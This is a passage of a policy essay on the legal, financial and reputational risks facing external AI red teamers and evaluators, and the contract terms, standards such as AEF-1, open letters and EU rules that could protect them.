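| People protected | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff and volunteers, among others | Employees and independent contractors |
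| What they can report | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | Breaches of EU law in listed areas | Breaches of federal law, certain security lapses, and substantial and specific dangers to the public |
| Where they can report it | State attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority to act | The company, public authorities and, under some conditions, the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people in the company with authority to act |

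California's SB 53 doesn't protect a METR researcher working inside OpenAI from retaliation by OpenAI, because the researcher is still METR's employee. It doesn't cover freelance red teamers either. The broader rule in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm.

SB 53 might not have helped Korbak, even though he was an employee, because it protects reports to officials and to people with authority inside the company, and METR is neither. Balesni's discussions with board members and executives are closer to what the law protects, but he would need to show that he had told them about a danger or violation that it covers and that OpenAI dismissed him for doing so.

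The federal bill would protect a red teamer whom OpenAI pays as an independent contractor, but it might not protect METR's staff, whom OpenAI neither employs nor pays. An evaluator that refuses payment to stay independent could therefore have a weaker claim than one that accepts it. Twenty House Democrats have also written to Altman asking him to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*), but their letter can't give anyone a right to sue.

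The EU directive suits external testers best. It covers unpaid work, and its definition of retaliation includes omissions that harm someone because of what they reported. A tester could argue that not being invited back is such an omission. The directive also lists blacklisting and the early cancellation of a contract for services as examples of retaliation. Once a tester shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the company must prove that it had a legitimate reason for its decision. That would help with the hardest part of such a case, which is showing why the company chose someone else, because the company holds that evidence.

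But the directive works through the laws of EU countries, so it may be of little use to a Californian evaluator in a dispute with a Californian company. It also requires some connection through work. Someone who tests a public chatbot at home without being invited would probably fall outside all three.

Even the broadest of these laws protects only some reports. A company can publish a weak argument, like the one METR criticised in Anthropic's February risk report, without breaking the law or creating a specific danger. An evaluator who lost access for pointing it out would probably have no claim. A court can order an employer to give someone their job back, but it may be much less willing to make a company share its next unreleased model.

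## Who agrees to test, and who stays away

Whistleblower laws leave most external testers unprotected, so people invited to test have to judge the risk for themselves. As a simple rule, they agree if the pay, the credit and the purpose are worth more to them than the legal trouble, damage to their reputation and loss of time they expect. The purpose might be to prevent a disaster, or just to enjoy the puzzle.

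Legal trouble and lost work may never happen, so each counts as an expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.

### A freelancer and a professor

In this invented example, an AI company offers a freelance writer 25 hours of red teaming at $100 an hour, or $2,500 in all. The freelancer sees a 1 percent chance of a legal dispute that would cost $150,000, and a 10 percent chance of losing $20,000 of work from clients who dislike AI companies. The expected cost is:

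0.01 × $150,000 + 0.10 × $20,000 = $1,500 + $2,000 = $3,500

On average the freelancer would lose $1,000, so they should accept only if the credit and the purpose are worth at least that much to them. This ignores their time. If other clients would have paid the same rate for those 25 hours, the fee only replaces lost income, and the credit and purpose have to be worth the full $3,500.

Suppose the company makes the same offer to a professor. Her university's lawyers would handle any dispute, and she has no clients to lose, so she expects to keep nearly the whole fee. Even if she fears for her reputation as much as the freelancer does, she comes out $500 ahead. A company that invited a hundred freelancers and a hundred professors could end up with mostly professors on its team without preferring them.

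The answer depends heavily on the freelancer's guesses. If they put the chance of a legal dispute at 1 in 1,000, the expected cost falls to $2,150 and they gain $350. There seems to be no public case of an AI company suing a good-faith safety tester, so 1 percent may well be too high. But a $150,000 cost would bankrupt many freelancers, who could sensibly refuse even a small chance of it. A company can also do damage without suing. According to an article in Lawfare, researchers said that legal threats were disruptive and costly even when the legal basis was doubtful and nobody followed through.

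The experiments on people who use AI suggest that the chance of losing clients depends on the profession. An illustrator might put it at 30 percent, which alone gives an expected cost of $6,000, while a programmer might put it near zero.

### What a team misses when people refuse

Refusals do the most harm when the people who refuse would have noticed different things from the people who accept. Otherwise the company can make up for the refusals by inviting more testers.

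Suppose that 5 percent of potential testers would notice a particular flaw. If the company picks 40 testers at random, the chance that none of them would notice it is 0.95^40, or about 13 percent, so the chance that at least one would is about 87 percent. If people who would notice the flaw are half as likely as others to join, their share of the team falls to about 2.5 percent, and the chance that the team includes at least one of them falls to 64 percent. The company would need about 81 testers to get back to 87 percent.

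The loss is small for obvious flaws. If one person in five would notice a flaw, halving the share of such people still leaves a 98.5 percent chance that the team includes at least one of them. For a flaw that only one person in a hundred would notice, halving their share lowers the chance from 33 percent to 18 percent.

Members of the GPT-4 red team noticed different things. Roya Pakzad could compare what the model made up in Farsi and in English because she spoke both. Boru Gollo, the lawyer from Nairobi, told Murgia that at one point the model "acted like a white person talking to me" and gave prejudiced answers about particular groups. Maarten Sap, who is queer, tried hard to get the model to talk him into conversion therapy, even posing as a religious person from the American South, but it resisted.

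A tester's academic training can also affect what they look for. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of prompts for attacking models. The interviewees' disciplines affected whether they saw red teaming as open exploration or as sorting outputs into categories. Someone who sorts outputs into known categories is less likely to find a harm that has no category yet.

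### Who has tested

OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that it chose its GPT-4 testers for their research or experience in particular areas of risk, which favoured people with a lot of higher education or time in industry. The testers also typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Britain. OpenAI thought this had probably influenced how they interpreted risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It also thought its way of finding testers favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

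Murgia listed 14 of the testers with their affiliations. Ten were affiliated with a university or college, and the other four were at a think tank, a law firm, a nonprofit and a start-up. None was listed as a freelancer. This fits the invented example but is weak evidence for the rule, because OpenAI sought researchers and industry professionals and could have ended up with the same team even if nobody had refused. OpenAI didn't say how many people turned it down.

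A year later, the pool of testers for GPT-4o was broader. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, it had more than 100 external red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. They may have lived in fewer countries, since someone with a Kenyan background may live in California.

OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). That is a large group, but readers can't tell from its size who is missing.

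Companies also depend less on human testers than they used to. OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one powerful chip. Automated searches work well for jailbreaks because a program can check whether the model answered a forbidden question. They are less useful for problems like the one Gollo noticed, because someone has to recognise the problem before anyone can write a program to look for it.

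### Why people test, and whether they want their names on it

Plenty of people attack AI models without pay or an invitation. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. Their main motives were curiosity and fun, with some concern about the harm models could do. They included professors, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates, while others had stopped at high school or dropped out of community college.

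For people like these, the purpose can outweigh the risks even without pay. But a team of people who test for fun has its own bias. Its members may love finding an ingenious jailbreak but have no patience for asking the same medical question in ten dialects.

Credit attracts some people and puts off others. In *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, a survey of 414 security researchers published by the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), 53 percent expected at least an acknowledgement when they reported a flaw to a company, but 14 percent preferred to stay anonymous. Only 15 percent expected payment. Many of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed had already posted their attacks online, yet the paper lists their job titles separately from their participant numbers because linking the two would have identified them. One participant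 asked not to be named beside his remark about subjugating AI agents.

That study offers little evidence about people who stay away. The researchers started with those who were most active in online discussions, then asked them to suggest others. They approached 12 practitioners who weren't men, and only four agreed to an interview. The paper doesn't say why the other eight didn't take part. They may have feared harassment, been busy, or had other reasons. Likewise, *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of 17 people involved in red teaming in China, included only people who had already handled harmful AI output.

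The simple rule also leaves out testers' distress. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) notes that there is little research on red teamers' mental health. People from a group that a model insults may decline or quit, though they may also be the most likely to notice a subtle insult.

### Legal fear among security researchers

No one seems to have surveyed people who turned down an AI company's invitation to test. The closest evidence on legal risk comes from computer security, where people have long argued about a chilling effect, in which fear of punishment deters lawful and useful work.

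*Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who had posted to security mailing lists. The NTIA survey came out of a process that began in September 2015, and the questionnaire was open by April 2016, when Rapid7's *Vulnerability Disclosure and Handling Surveys* (2016) encouraged people to fill it in. The most recent survey, *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), asked researchers and journalists about legal threats and threats from criminals.

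| | Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | NTIA | Doe and Whittaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 110 researchers, from 1,369 invited | 414 researchers | 90 researchers and 22 journalists |
| Legal threats received | 22% had been threatened, and two people had been sued | No figure | 52% of researchers had been threatened |
| Effect of fear | 38% had avoided studying a product over legal concerns | 60% said legal threats might stop them working with a company to disclose a flaw | 44% of all respondents said fear of threats had affected their work |
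| Signs of persistence | About 31% of those who had feared legal action disagreed that legal concerns had made them avoid a product | 92% generally coordinated with the company or a third party | 63% of those who received legal threats didn't retract or change their work |

Fear was therefore common in these groups, but most people carried on. The NTIA report concluded that fear of legal action "is not a barrier per se", though it might change how researchers disclose a flaw. Its question was also about reporting flaws, and people who are too afraid to report a flaw may still look for one.

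People reacted to threats very differently. Of the 2017 survey respondents who had received a threat, half strongly agreed that legal concerns had made them avoid a product, while 29 percent strongly disagreed. One respondent kept a flaw secret for a decade, and another destroyed their notes. Others published anonymously or became more determined to publish. If AI testers react in the same way, those who keep testing despite legal threats will be unusually stubborn or well protected, but not necessarily the best testers.

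None of these samples was random. People who have been threatened may be more likely to answer a survey about threats, which would make the problem look worse than it is. But people who had already given up the research were less likely to see the questionnaire, which would make the problem look milder than it is. It is hard to say which bias is bigger.

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also tested whether companies treat academic and independent researchers differently. Two academics and two independent researchers wrote to 75 companies and asked for permission to examine a product. The team excluded cases where it couldn't confirm delivery or had ended the exchange. Among the rest, the academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies and the independents from 2 of 20. Most companies never answered the independents. The gap was statistically significant, but only four people asked, and the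 two academics had more than 35,000 citations between them, so it might reflect their fame as much as their employers.

Having an employer doesn't always make a researcher bolder, either. Three other researchers, two of them academics, agreed to help with the study and then withdrew. Two of the three feared retribution from companies that they or their staff often dealt with, and some of their projects had company funding. Doe and Whittaker found no significant difference between employed and self-employed researchers in how often they consulted a lawyer after a legal threat. Some respondents said their employer chose to retract work rather than risk a lawsuit. The professor in the example has a university lawyer, but that lawyer might tell her to turn down the offer.

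These surveys are most relevant to people who test AI models without an invitation. Tim Boucher gave up his research for fear of breaking the law, and Longpre and colleagues describe others who moved to less sensitive subjects. Invited testers have less to fear, because the company has agreed to the test.

### Programmes with plenty of volunteers

There is little sign that companies struggle to find testers, which suggests that these costs don't keep most people away. More than 500 people signed up for OpenAI's first bug bounty within days. Some public contests are bigger. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviews earlier red-teaming exercises and lists one from 2025 with at least 1,000 participants.

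A large group of participants can make up for many refusals. Even if only one participant in 200 would notice a flaw, a group of 1,000 has a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one who would.

But people in a contest look for what earns points. In HackAPrompt, a global competition, the goal was almost always to make a model print one fixed phrase, and Inie and colleagues wondered whether this had influenced the entrants' strategies. An entrant who noticed that the model invented more facts in Farsi would have earned nothing. Contests also make taking part less risky, because the organisers give permission and few people would treat an entry as approval of a product, so the freelancer who turns down a confidential project might happily enter a contest.

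A large number of volunteers can also hide the fact that everyone who would notice a particular flaw has stayed away. The volunteers will then miss that flaw, however many of them there are.

### Networks, language, money and equipment

Many people are missing from testing for reasons unrelated to lawsuits or angry colleagues. The company may never have asked them. OpenAI blamed its own selection for the narrowness of the GPT-4 team, and Ahmad and colleagues write that the ideal mix of professions, education, genders, ages, locations and languages among testers may depend on the system. The GPT-4o testers spoke 45 languages between them, probably because OpenAI looked for such people. Legal and social risks seem unlikely to have fallen enough in a year to explain it.

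A lack of equipment and money keeps others out. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied 12 African evaluation projects and three tests that national AI safety institutes ran together. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the exercise and its main testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. The paper cites a United Nations estimate that only 5 percent of Africa's AI talent has enough computing power. Testing in a language that models handle poorly can also cost more for each useful answer, and because providers charge in dollars, a fall in the local currency raises the price further.

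Better-funded evaluators face some of the same limits. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists financial, capacity and information problems among outside evaluators, including very short deadlines. An organisation that declines a two-week test may have no staff available.

These causes are hard to separate because they often affect the same people. A freelancer in Nairobi may have no university lawyer, no friends at OpenAI and no budget for computing. A promise not to sue would remove the first problem, but it wouldn't get the freelancer invited to test.

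Companies could learn more by recording whom they invite, who declines and why. People don't always give their real reasons, so an experiment would be better. A company could send the same invitation to everyone on a list but randomly offer some people a promise to cover their legal costs, others a higher fee and a third group the option of anonymity. If the legal promise doubled the share who accepted from 30 to 60 percent, about 40 invitations with the promise and 40 without would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 40 to 50 percent would take nearly 400 of each, more than most testing programmes send, so a single company could miss an effect that size unless it pooled its records with others.

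## Protections that AI companies could offer

A company that wants more outside testers can pay them more or take on some of their risk. A promise to pay legal costs would help a freelancer more than a professor whose university already has lawyers. An illustrator might prefer anonymity, while METR would rather have the right to publish.

Evaluation organisations have already written down many of the terms they want. No comparable document seems to exist for individual testers.

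### AEF-1

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio and the RAND Corporation among the forum's other founding members, and says the European Union's AI Office endorsed the standard's key provisions.

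SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, has explained how it meets each condition. It asks for a version of the model close to the one the company will release, and another without safeguards. If it doesn't get enough access, it says so in its public report. SecureBio chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. The company sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but it can't remove a result for being unfavorable. If SecureBio cuts something, it tells readers whether the cut materially affects the conclusions. It asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others, and it never accepts money that depends on the results.

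Evaluators can adopt AEF-1 without any company signing it, and they enforce it by turning down work on worse terms. Refusing gives SecureBio some leverage because few groups can do its work. A freelance red teamer who turned down the same terms would probably lose the job to someone else.

The forum cites Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. All three helped found the forum, so their adoption is weak evidence that anyone else finds the standard workable. They have also applied it with some exceptions and gaps. SecureBio withholds details that could help someone build a weapon, even where the standard would otherwise favour openness. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's Frontier Risk Report leaves out some supporting context without publicly marking each omission. That may still comply with AEF-1, which SecureBio describes as requiring evaluators to say whether omissions matter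 but not to list them all.

Bak-Coleman found a clearer gap in the same METR report. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on the report, which assessed OpenAI and other companies. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his recent job at OpenAI because he no longer held it.

Scientific journals usually ask about past interests as well. PNAS, for example, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 could easily adopt the same rule, since it would only require evaluators to disclose past jobs and would not exclude anyone for having held them. Charnock and colleagues argue that excluding everyone with a past connection to an AI company would be impractical because so few people have the expertise.

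Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 forbids the assessed company from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. AEF-1 does require the evaluator to disclose a competitor's shareholding. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A member with ties to a competing drug company can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

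A longer checklist wouldn't solve every problem. In Bak-Coleman's hypothetical example, an evaluator worries that if he writes a harsh report, he will lose a job offer from the company and his next invitation. He could disclose the job offer, but nothing he writes on a form can guarantee the invitation.

### The open letter of September 2026

The AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, on September 18, 2026, days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators. The letter had more than 100 signatories at first and later more than 200, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan.

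The letter asks companies to leave evaluators in full control of what they write. An AI company shouldn't own or govern an embedded evaluator, do other significant business with it, or pay it according to what it finds. Companies should limit the scope of NDAs and let evaluators publish their evidence as well as their conclusions. They could request redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, personal privacy, security or public safety.

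The letter also says companies should shield evaluators from retaliation for unflattering findings or reasonable choices of method. This includes "reasonable protections against retaliatory litigation" and funding arrangements that leave evaluators confident they will keep their income after a harsh report.

These conditions are stronger than most testers get, but the letter leaves open to negotiation how many days a company has to request redactions and which protections against lawsuits count as reasonable. The exception for intellectual property could also be very wide. Anthropic could probably have defended many of its cuts to METR's November report under the letter's wording.

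Some of the forum's own members would find it hard to meet the condition on other business. In its review of 2025, SecureBio said its funding included a large philanthropic grant, grants from an industry forum, evaluation projects with frontier labs and income from licensing its tests. SecureBio isn't one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, so the letter doesn't apply to its evaluation projects. But if the forum extended the condition to every evaluator, SecureBio might have to give up some of this income.

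The letter covers only embedded evaluators. A company could follow it fully and still give much worse terms to a red teamer working from home, an artist with early access to a video generator, and a reviewer with a preview model.

### NDAs that end, and narrow redactions

The easiest way for an AI company to limit how long testers must stay silent is to put an end date in the NDA. If the NDA ended when the model was released, a red teamer who had reported five problems and saw only two in the system card could describe the other three that day. The company would lose some control over its launch, and competitors would learn how an early version had behaved. The company could instead ask testers to stay silent for six months after release, but the findings might be out of date by then.

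A confidentiality requirement that ends only when the model is released will never end if the company doesn't release it. The contract can prevent this by also setting a calendar date and ending the requirement on whichever comes first. Details that would help someone cause serious harm, such as a working jailbreak for biology questions, still need to stay confidential after that. An end date also doesn't help a tester who stays quiet to remain on good terms with the company, as Labenz did.

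A right to publish matters most to testing organisations, whose reputations depend on their reports. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the company a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions, while the evaluator keeps editorial control. The contract should also specify what happens if the company doesn't respond by the deadline. If the evaluator can then publish, the company can't block a report by ignoring it.

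AEF-1 and Charnock and colleagues both call for evaluators to say whether redactions are material, meaning important to the conclusions. This helps readers judge how far to rely on the remaining evidence. But a redaction can remove the main reason to believe a conclusion without changing the conclusion itself, as in METR's November report on Anthropic.

Charnock and colleagues also suggest that an exit clause could persuade nervous companies to take part. The company could block the findings, but the public would still learn that an assessment had taken place, who did it and why. This might help an evaluator get access the first time, but it would work badly as a permanent arrangement because the company could publish every favourable report and block the rest. Readers might come to assume the worst about a missing report, which would give companies a reason to avoid using the clause, but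 they still would not know what the evaluator had found.

Companies have a legal reason to be wary of hosting evaluators. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and an evaluator's notes could likewise be used against an AI company in court. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing them.

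Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators notify the company of any legal demand for their records, where the law allows, and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. These steps mainly protect the company, so it would be fair for the company to pay the evaluator's lawyer.

### Names and endorsements

A statement that taking part in testing is not an endorsement protects a tester's reputation and takes a company very little effort or expense. OpenAI included one in the GPT-4 report, but readers could easily miss it. A company could put the statement beside the testers' names and let each tester add a sentence or two. If Labenz had been able to write "I told OpenAI that it did not have this model under control", it would have been clear that listing his name did not signal his approval.

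That would be much less comfortable for the company, which might respond by inviting fewer outspoken people. When SecureBio can disclose its results, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, so that readers see its findings in context. It avoids asking for space in the company's document.

Good wording can't make up for a poor test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people." If the company gave a tester two days and a weak version of the model, readers need to know that more than they need a disclaimer.

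AI companies could let testers choose between public credit and anonymity, which would help those whose colleagues dislike AI companies. A company could show testers the page where their names would appear before asking them to choose, and leave out the name of anyone who doesn't reply. It could also give anonymous testers a private letter confirming their work, to use when applying for jobs.

Forum AI, a company that recruits experts to judge AI systems, uses no anonymous raters. In *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*, it argues that well-known people are harder to pressure or win over quietly because they have reputations to protect. This is plausible for a former minister or a famous doctor. But the threat to a junior illustrator's reputation comes from other illustrators, and naming the illustrator makes that threat worse.

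Anonymous testing also hides conflicts of interest. A company could partly fix this by publishing totals, for instance that 3 of its 20 testers had worked for it in the past four years. Readers would still have to trust the company's count unless someone independent checked the list.

### Fair pay and legal costs

Paying testers for their time is most important for artists, because companies have often offered them access and publicity instead. If OpenAI had paid all 300 artists in the Sora programme for 25 hours at $100 an hour, it would have spent $750,000, a small amount for a company worth $150 billion. This would have addressed the complaint about unpaid labour, but not the one about art washing.

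Paying preview reviewers can do more harm than good, because viewers may discount their praise. Covering travel and computing costs creates the same problem on a smaller scale. Reviewers would benefit more from accurate information about which version they are testing and what has changed since. Dan Shipper says his team didn't get this information for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Legal indemnity is a promise to pay someone's legal costs and any damages if they get sued. A safe harbour does less, because it is only the company's own promise not to sue. If an artist uses an unreleased video generator and it produces a film studio's character, the studio could still sue the artist despite a safe harbour, but an indemnity would pay for the artist's defence.

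In the earlier invented example, a full indemnity would remove the $1,500 that the freelancer expected to lose to legal disputes, so they would gain $500 on average instead of losing $1,000.

The company would take on the $1,500 expected cost, but it can bear the risk much more easily because it can spread it across many freelancers, which no freelancer can do. If it made the same promise to 100 freelancers, it would expect to pay $150,000 in total, or only $15,000 if the true chance of a dispute is 1 in 1,000. A company that thinks lawsuits are extremely unlikely should therefore expect an indemnity to cost little.

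An indemnity can still fail to protect a tester if it has a low cap, or if it excludes "misconduct" and lets the company decide what that means. It won't help a tester who faces criminal charges, and it could become worthless if the company goes bankrupt. The company will also reasonably refuse to cover testing outside the agreed scope, so the contract has to describe that scope clearly.

Charnock and colleagues favour a contractual safe harbour that covers testing within the agreed scope and findings reported through the agreed process. They also want the contract to preserve any whistleblowing rights the evaluator has. The legal protections they recommend do not include an indemnity, and neither does the open letter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends making safe harbours conditional on following established good practice.

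### A route to the board

A formal route to the company's board would help testers who think the staff are ignoring a serious danger. The open letter calls for embedded evaluators to have "prompt and unfiltered communication" with boards and other oversight bodies. Labenz had to reach a board member on his own, and OpenAI's staff then told her not to trust him.

When METR told Anthropic about a fault that left some of its AI agents unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. But Charnock and colleagues found no sign in METR's public report of a formal process that would have applied if Anthropic had refused to fix it. They recommend that unresolved concerns go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body, and in exceptional cases to a government.

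The same steps could work for red teamers if a named safety officer sorted their reports first. If 100 red teamers could each write to the board, its members would soon stop reading. The officer would have to forward any warning of severe harm and couldn't work for the team releasing the model. Testers would need a copy of what the officer sent, so they could check whether their warning had been softened.

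This gives managers less control over how bad news reaches their superiors. It fails if the board's only response is to ask the same managers whether the tester is reliable. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings "carry little weight in actual decisions". Telling a tester what the board decided, even in one sentence, would make it harder for the board to do nothing.

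### Funding after an unwelcome report

A contract can easily guarantee the same payment whatever the evaluator finds, and both AEF-1 and the open letter rule out payment that depends on results. But a company that honors this guarantee can still decline to hire the evaluator again.

Several companies could pay into a shared fund that chooses the evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes such a fund and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the leading companies' industry body, provide the initial money. If five companies contributed equally and one left after a harsh report, the fund would lose 20 percent of its income, whereas an evaluator with that company as its only client would lose all of it. However, the companies would still control the industry body, and all five might prefer lenient evaluators.

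The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body that would accredit and fund evaluators. This would make evaluators more independent of the companies they judge. It would also give one body a lot of power over who can work in the field, so evaluators might worry about offending the clearinghouse instead of the companies.

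American banks and nuclear operators pay much of the cost of their own supervision through compulsory fees, which they can't withhold if they dislike a report. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, keeps staff on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. Charnock and colleagues use both as models for continuous assessment of AI companies.

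Embedded evaluators are approved in much the same way as international nuclear inspectors. A country must consent to each inspector, partly to protect its industrial secrets, and OpenAI approves each Transluce employee who works on site. But countries accept nuclear inspections under treaties, and embedded evaluators currently have no comparable legal backing. OpenAI has made only contracts and promises.

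### Cooling-off periods

Regulators also worry about where inspectors work next. For a year after leaving their agency, some senior American bank examiners can't take paid work from a bank they supervised, which removes part of the temptation to please a future employer. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions, so that someone who leaves an AI company would also have to wait before auditing it.

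AI companies may also want a waiting period to stop evaluators from taking their secrets to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues discuss both uses and acknowledge that the restrictions could make evaluators harder to recruit. An evaluator who earned $200,000 a year and was offered $500,000 by a competitor would lose $300,000 by waiting a year.

The company benefits from keeping its secrets, so it could fairly pay evaluators to wait before joining a competitor. It shouldn't pay them to wait before joining the company itself, because that would create the financial tie the waiting period is meant to prevent. A required wait before joining a competitor may be hard to enforce in California, which generally refuses to uphold contracts that stop people from working for a rival.

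Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between assessments so that they don't grow too friendly with the company's staff, as nuclear regulators do with their inspectors. A large regulator can manage this more easily than METR, where a replacement would spend weeks learning the company's systems. If an organisation can't spare anyone, a colleague who isn't embedded at the company could review the findings instead.

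### What the European code asks for

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models that pose systemic (very large-scale) risk. A company can skip this testing if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must also document external evaluations and protect whistleblowers.

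The Code's measure on monitoring models after release gives evaluators stronger protection. Signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators for their findings, in court or by technical means such as closing an account. In return, evaluators must respect certain limits, for example on using private data. The company generally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Companies have rarely accepted both a ban on retaliation and a limit on publication delays.

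This protection applies to evaluators whom the company has accepted and to models already on the market. It therefore does little for a red teamer working under an NDA before release, and nothing for an artist who makes films with an unreleased tool.

The AI Office, which enforces these rules, is also working out how to judge whether an evaluator is independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop where the office presented a scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. The system would score evaluators on their qualifications and on their freedom from the company's managerial, financial and operational influence.

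Scores could help evaluators in negotiations. If giving a company control over the findings lowered an evaluator's score, the company would have a reason to drop that clause from the contract. But small groups might score badly because they lack formal qualifications or stable funding, and companies might then hire only the large ones. The office says its views may change, and it has separately asked for expert advice on embedded evaluations (European Commission, *Call for participants*).

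### Who has these protections

The table compares the protections that different testers have now or that someone has formally requested for them. "None known" means there is no public evidence of the protection, though a private contract could include it.

| Protection | Evaluation organisations | Red teamers | Early-access artists | Preview reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDA with an end date | Open letter asks for narrower NDAs but sets no end date | Some OpenAI projects stay confidential indefinitely | None known for Sora's development details | Usually free to speak at launch |
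| Right to publish | Yes for METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI, with redactions | Own research, but often not confidential findings | Disputed in the Sora programme | Yes, after launch |
| Non-endorsement statement | Can publish their own | In the GPT-4 report | None known | Can state their own opinion |
| Credit or anonymity | Usually named | Usually named, one GPT-4o tester only in part | None known | Anonymity isn't practical |
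| Pay | OpenAI offers it, and some decline | About $100 an hour for most GPT-4 testers interviewed | Free access, with prizes for a few | Free access, sometimes with travel or paid time |
| Protection from lawsuits | Requested in the open letter, and promised to some under the EU code | Permission to test within the agreed scope | None known beyond permission | None known beyond permission |
| Route to the board | Requested in the open letter | None known | None known | None known |
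| Pay that doesn't depend on findings | Required by AEF-1 | Yes for hourly work, no for bounties | None known | None known |
| Future access after criticism | Requested in general terms | None known | None known | None known |

Evaluation organisations are better protected overall than other outside testers, especially on publication, lawsuits and access to the board, but some of these protections are only requests in the open letter. Red teamers often get paid, and reviewers can usually speak sooner than anyone else. Artists seem to have the least protection, although their peers are among the angriest.

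The comparison probably understates the protections some individuals have. Brundage and colleagues note that companies usually give outsiders non-public access under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Still, organisations can compare terms with one another through the forum and negotiate with the same company several times, which would produce this gap. A red teamer on a 25-hour project can't sensibly spend ten hours negotiating the contract.

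### Minimum terms for individuals

These minimum terms for red teamers, artists and reviewers are an inference from the evidence. No organisation has adopted them as a standard.

1. The NDA ends when the model is released or 12 months after the test, whichever comes first. Details that could help someone cause serious harm stay secret for longer.
2. The company has 30 days to request redactions from anything the tester wants to publish, and can request them only on grounds listed in the contract. If it doesn't reply, the tester can publish.
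3. The company pays for time at a rate that doesn't depend on the findings. Reviewers can refuse payment.
4. The company won't sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope, and it pays the tester's legal costs and damages if someone else sues over that work.
5. The company names testers only with their consent, after they have seen the page. A non-endorsement statement appears next to their names.
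6. A named safety officer must pass warnings of severe harm to the board, and the company can't remove a tester for contacting that officer.
7. The company tells artists and reviewers about major changes to the tool, and asks again before it uses their earlier praise.
8. If the company removes a tester partway through a project, it gives a written reason and pays for the work done.

The sixth term would have helped Labenz most, and the seventh would have helped Shipper. The second would have settled whether Sora testers could publish a film that mocked OpenAI. Reviewers may not need the first term, because they can usually speak at launch.

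The terms wouldn't be very expensive. For 100 freelancers paid as in the earlier example, fees would total $250,000, and the indemnity would have an expected cost of $150,000 even with the pessimistic guess about lawsuits. Companies may object more to losing control over what testers say during a launch, which is harder to put a dollar figure on.

A contract can't make an illustrator's colleagues approve of AI. These terms also wouldn't guarantee another invitation, and such a guarantee would be unreasonable because a company needs to bring in new people. The company could instead choose some testers by lottery from a pool of qualified applicants. A critic would then have the same chance of selection as everyone else in the pool, provided that the company couldn't quietly remove names.

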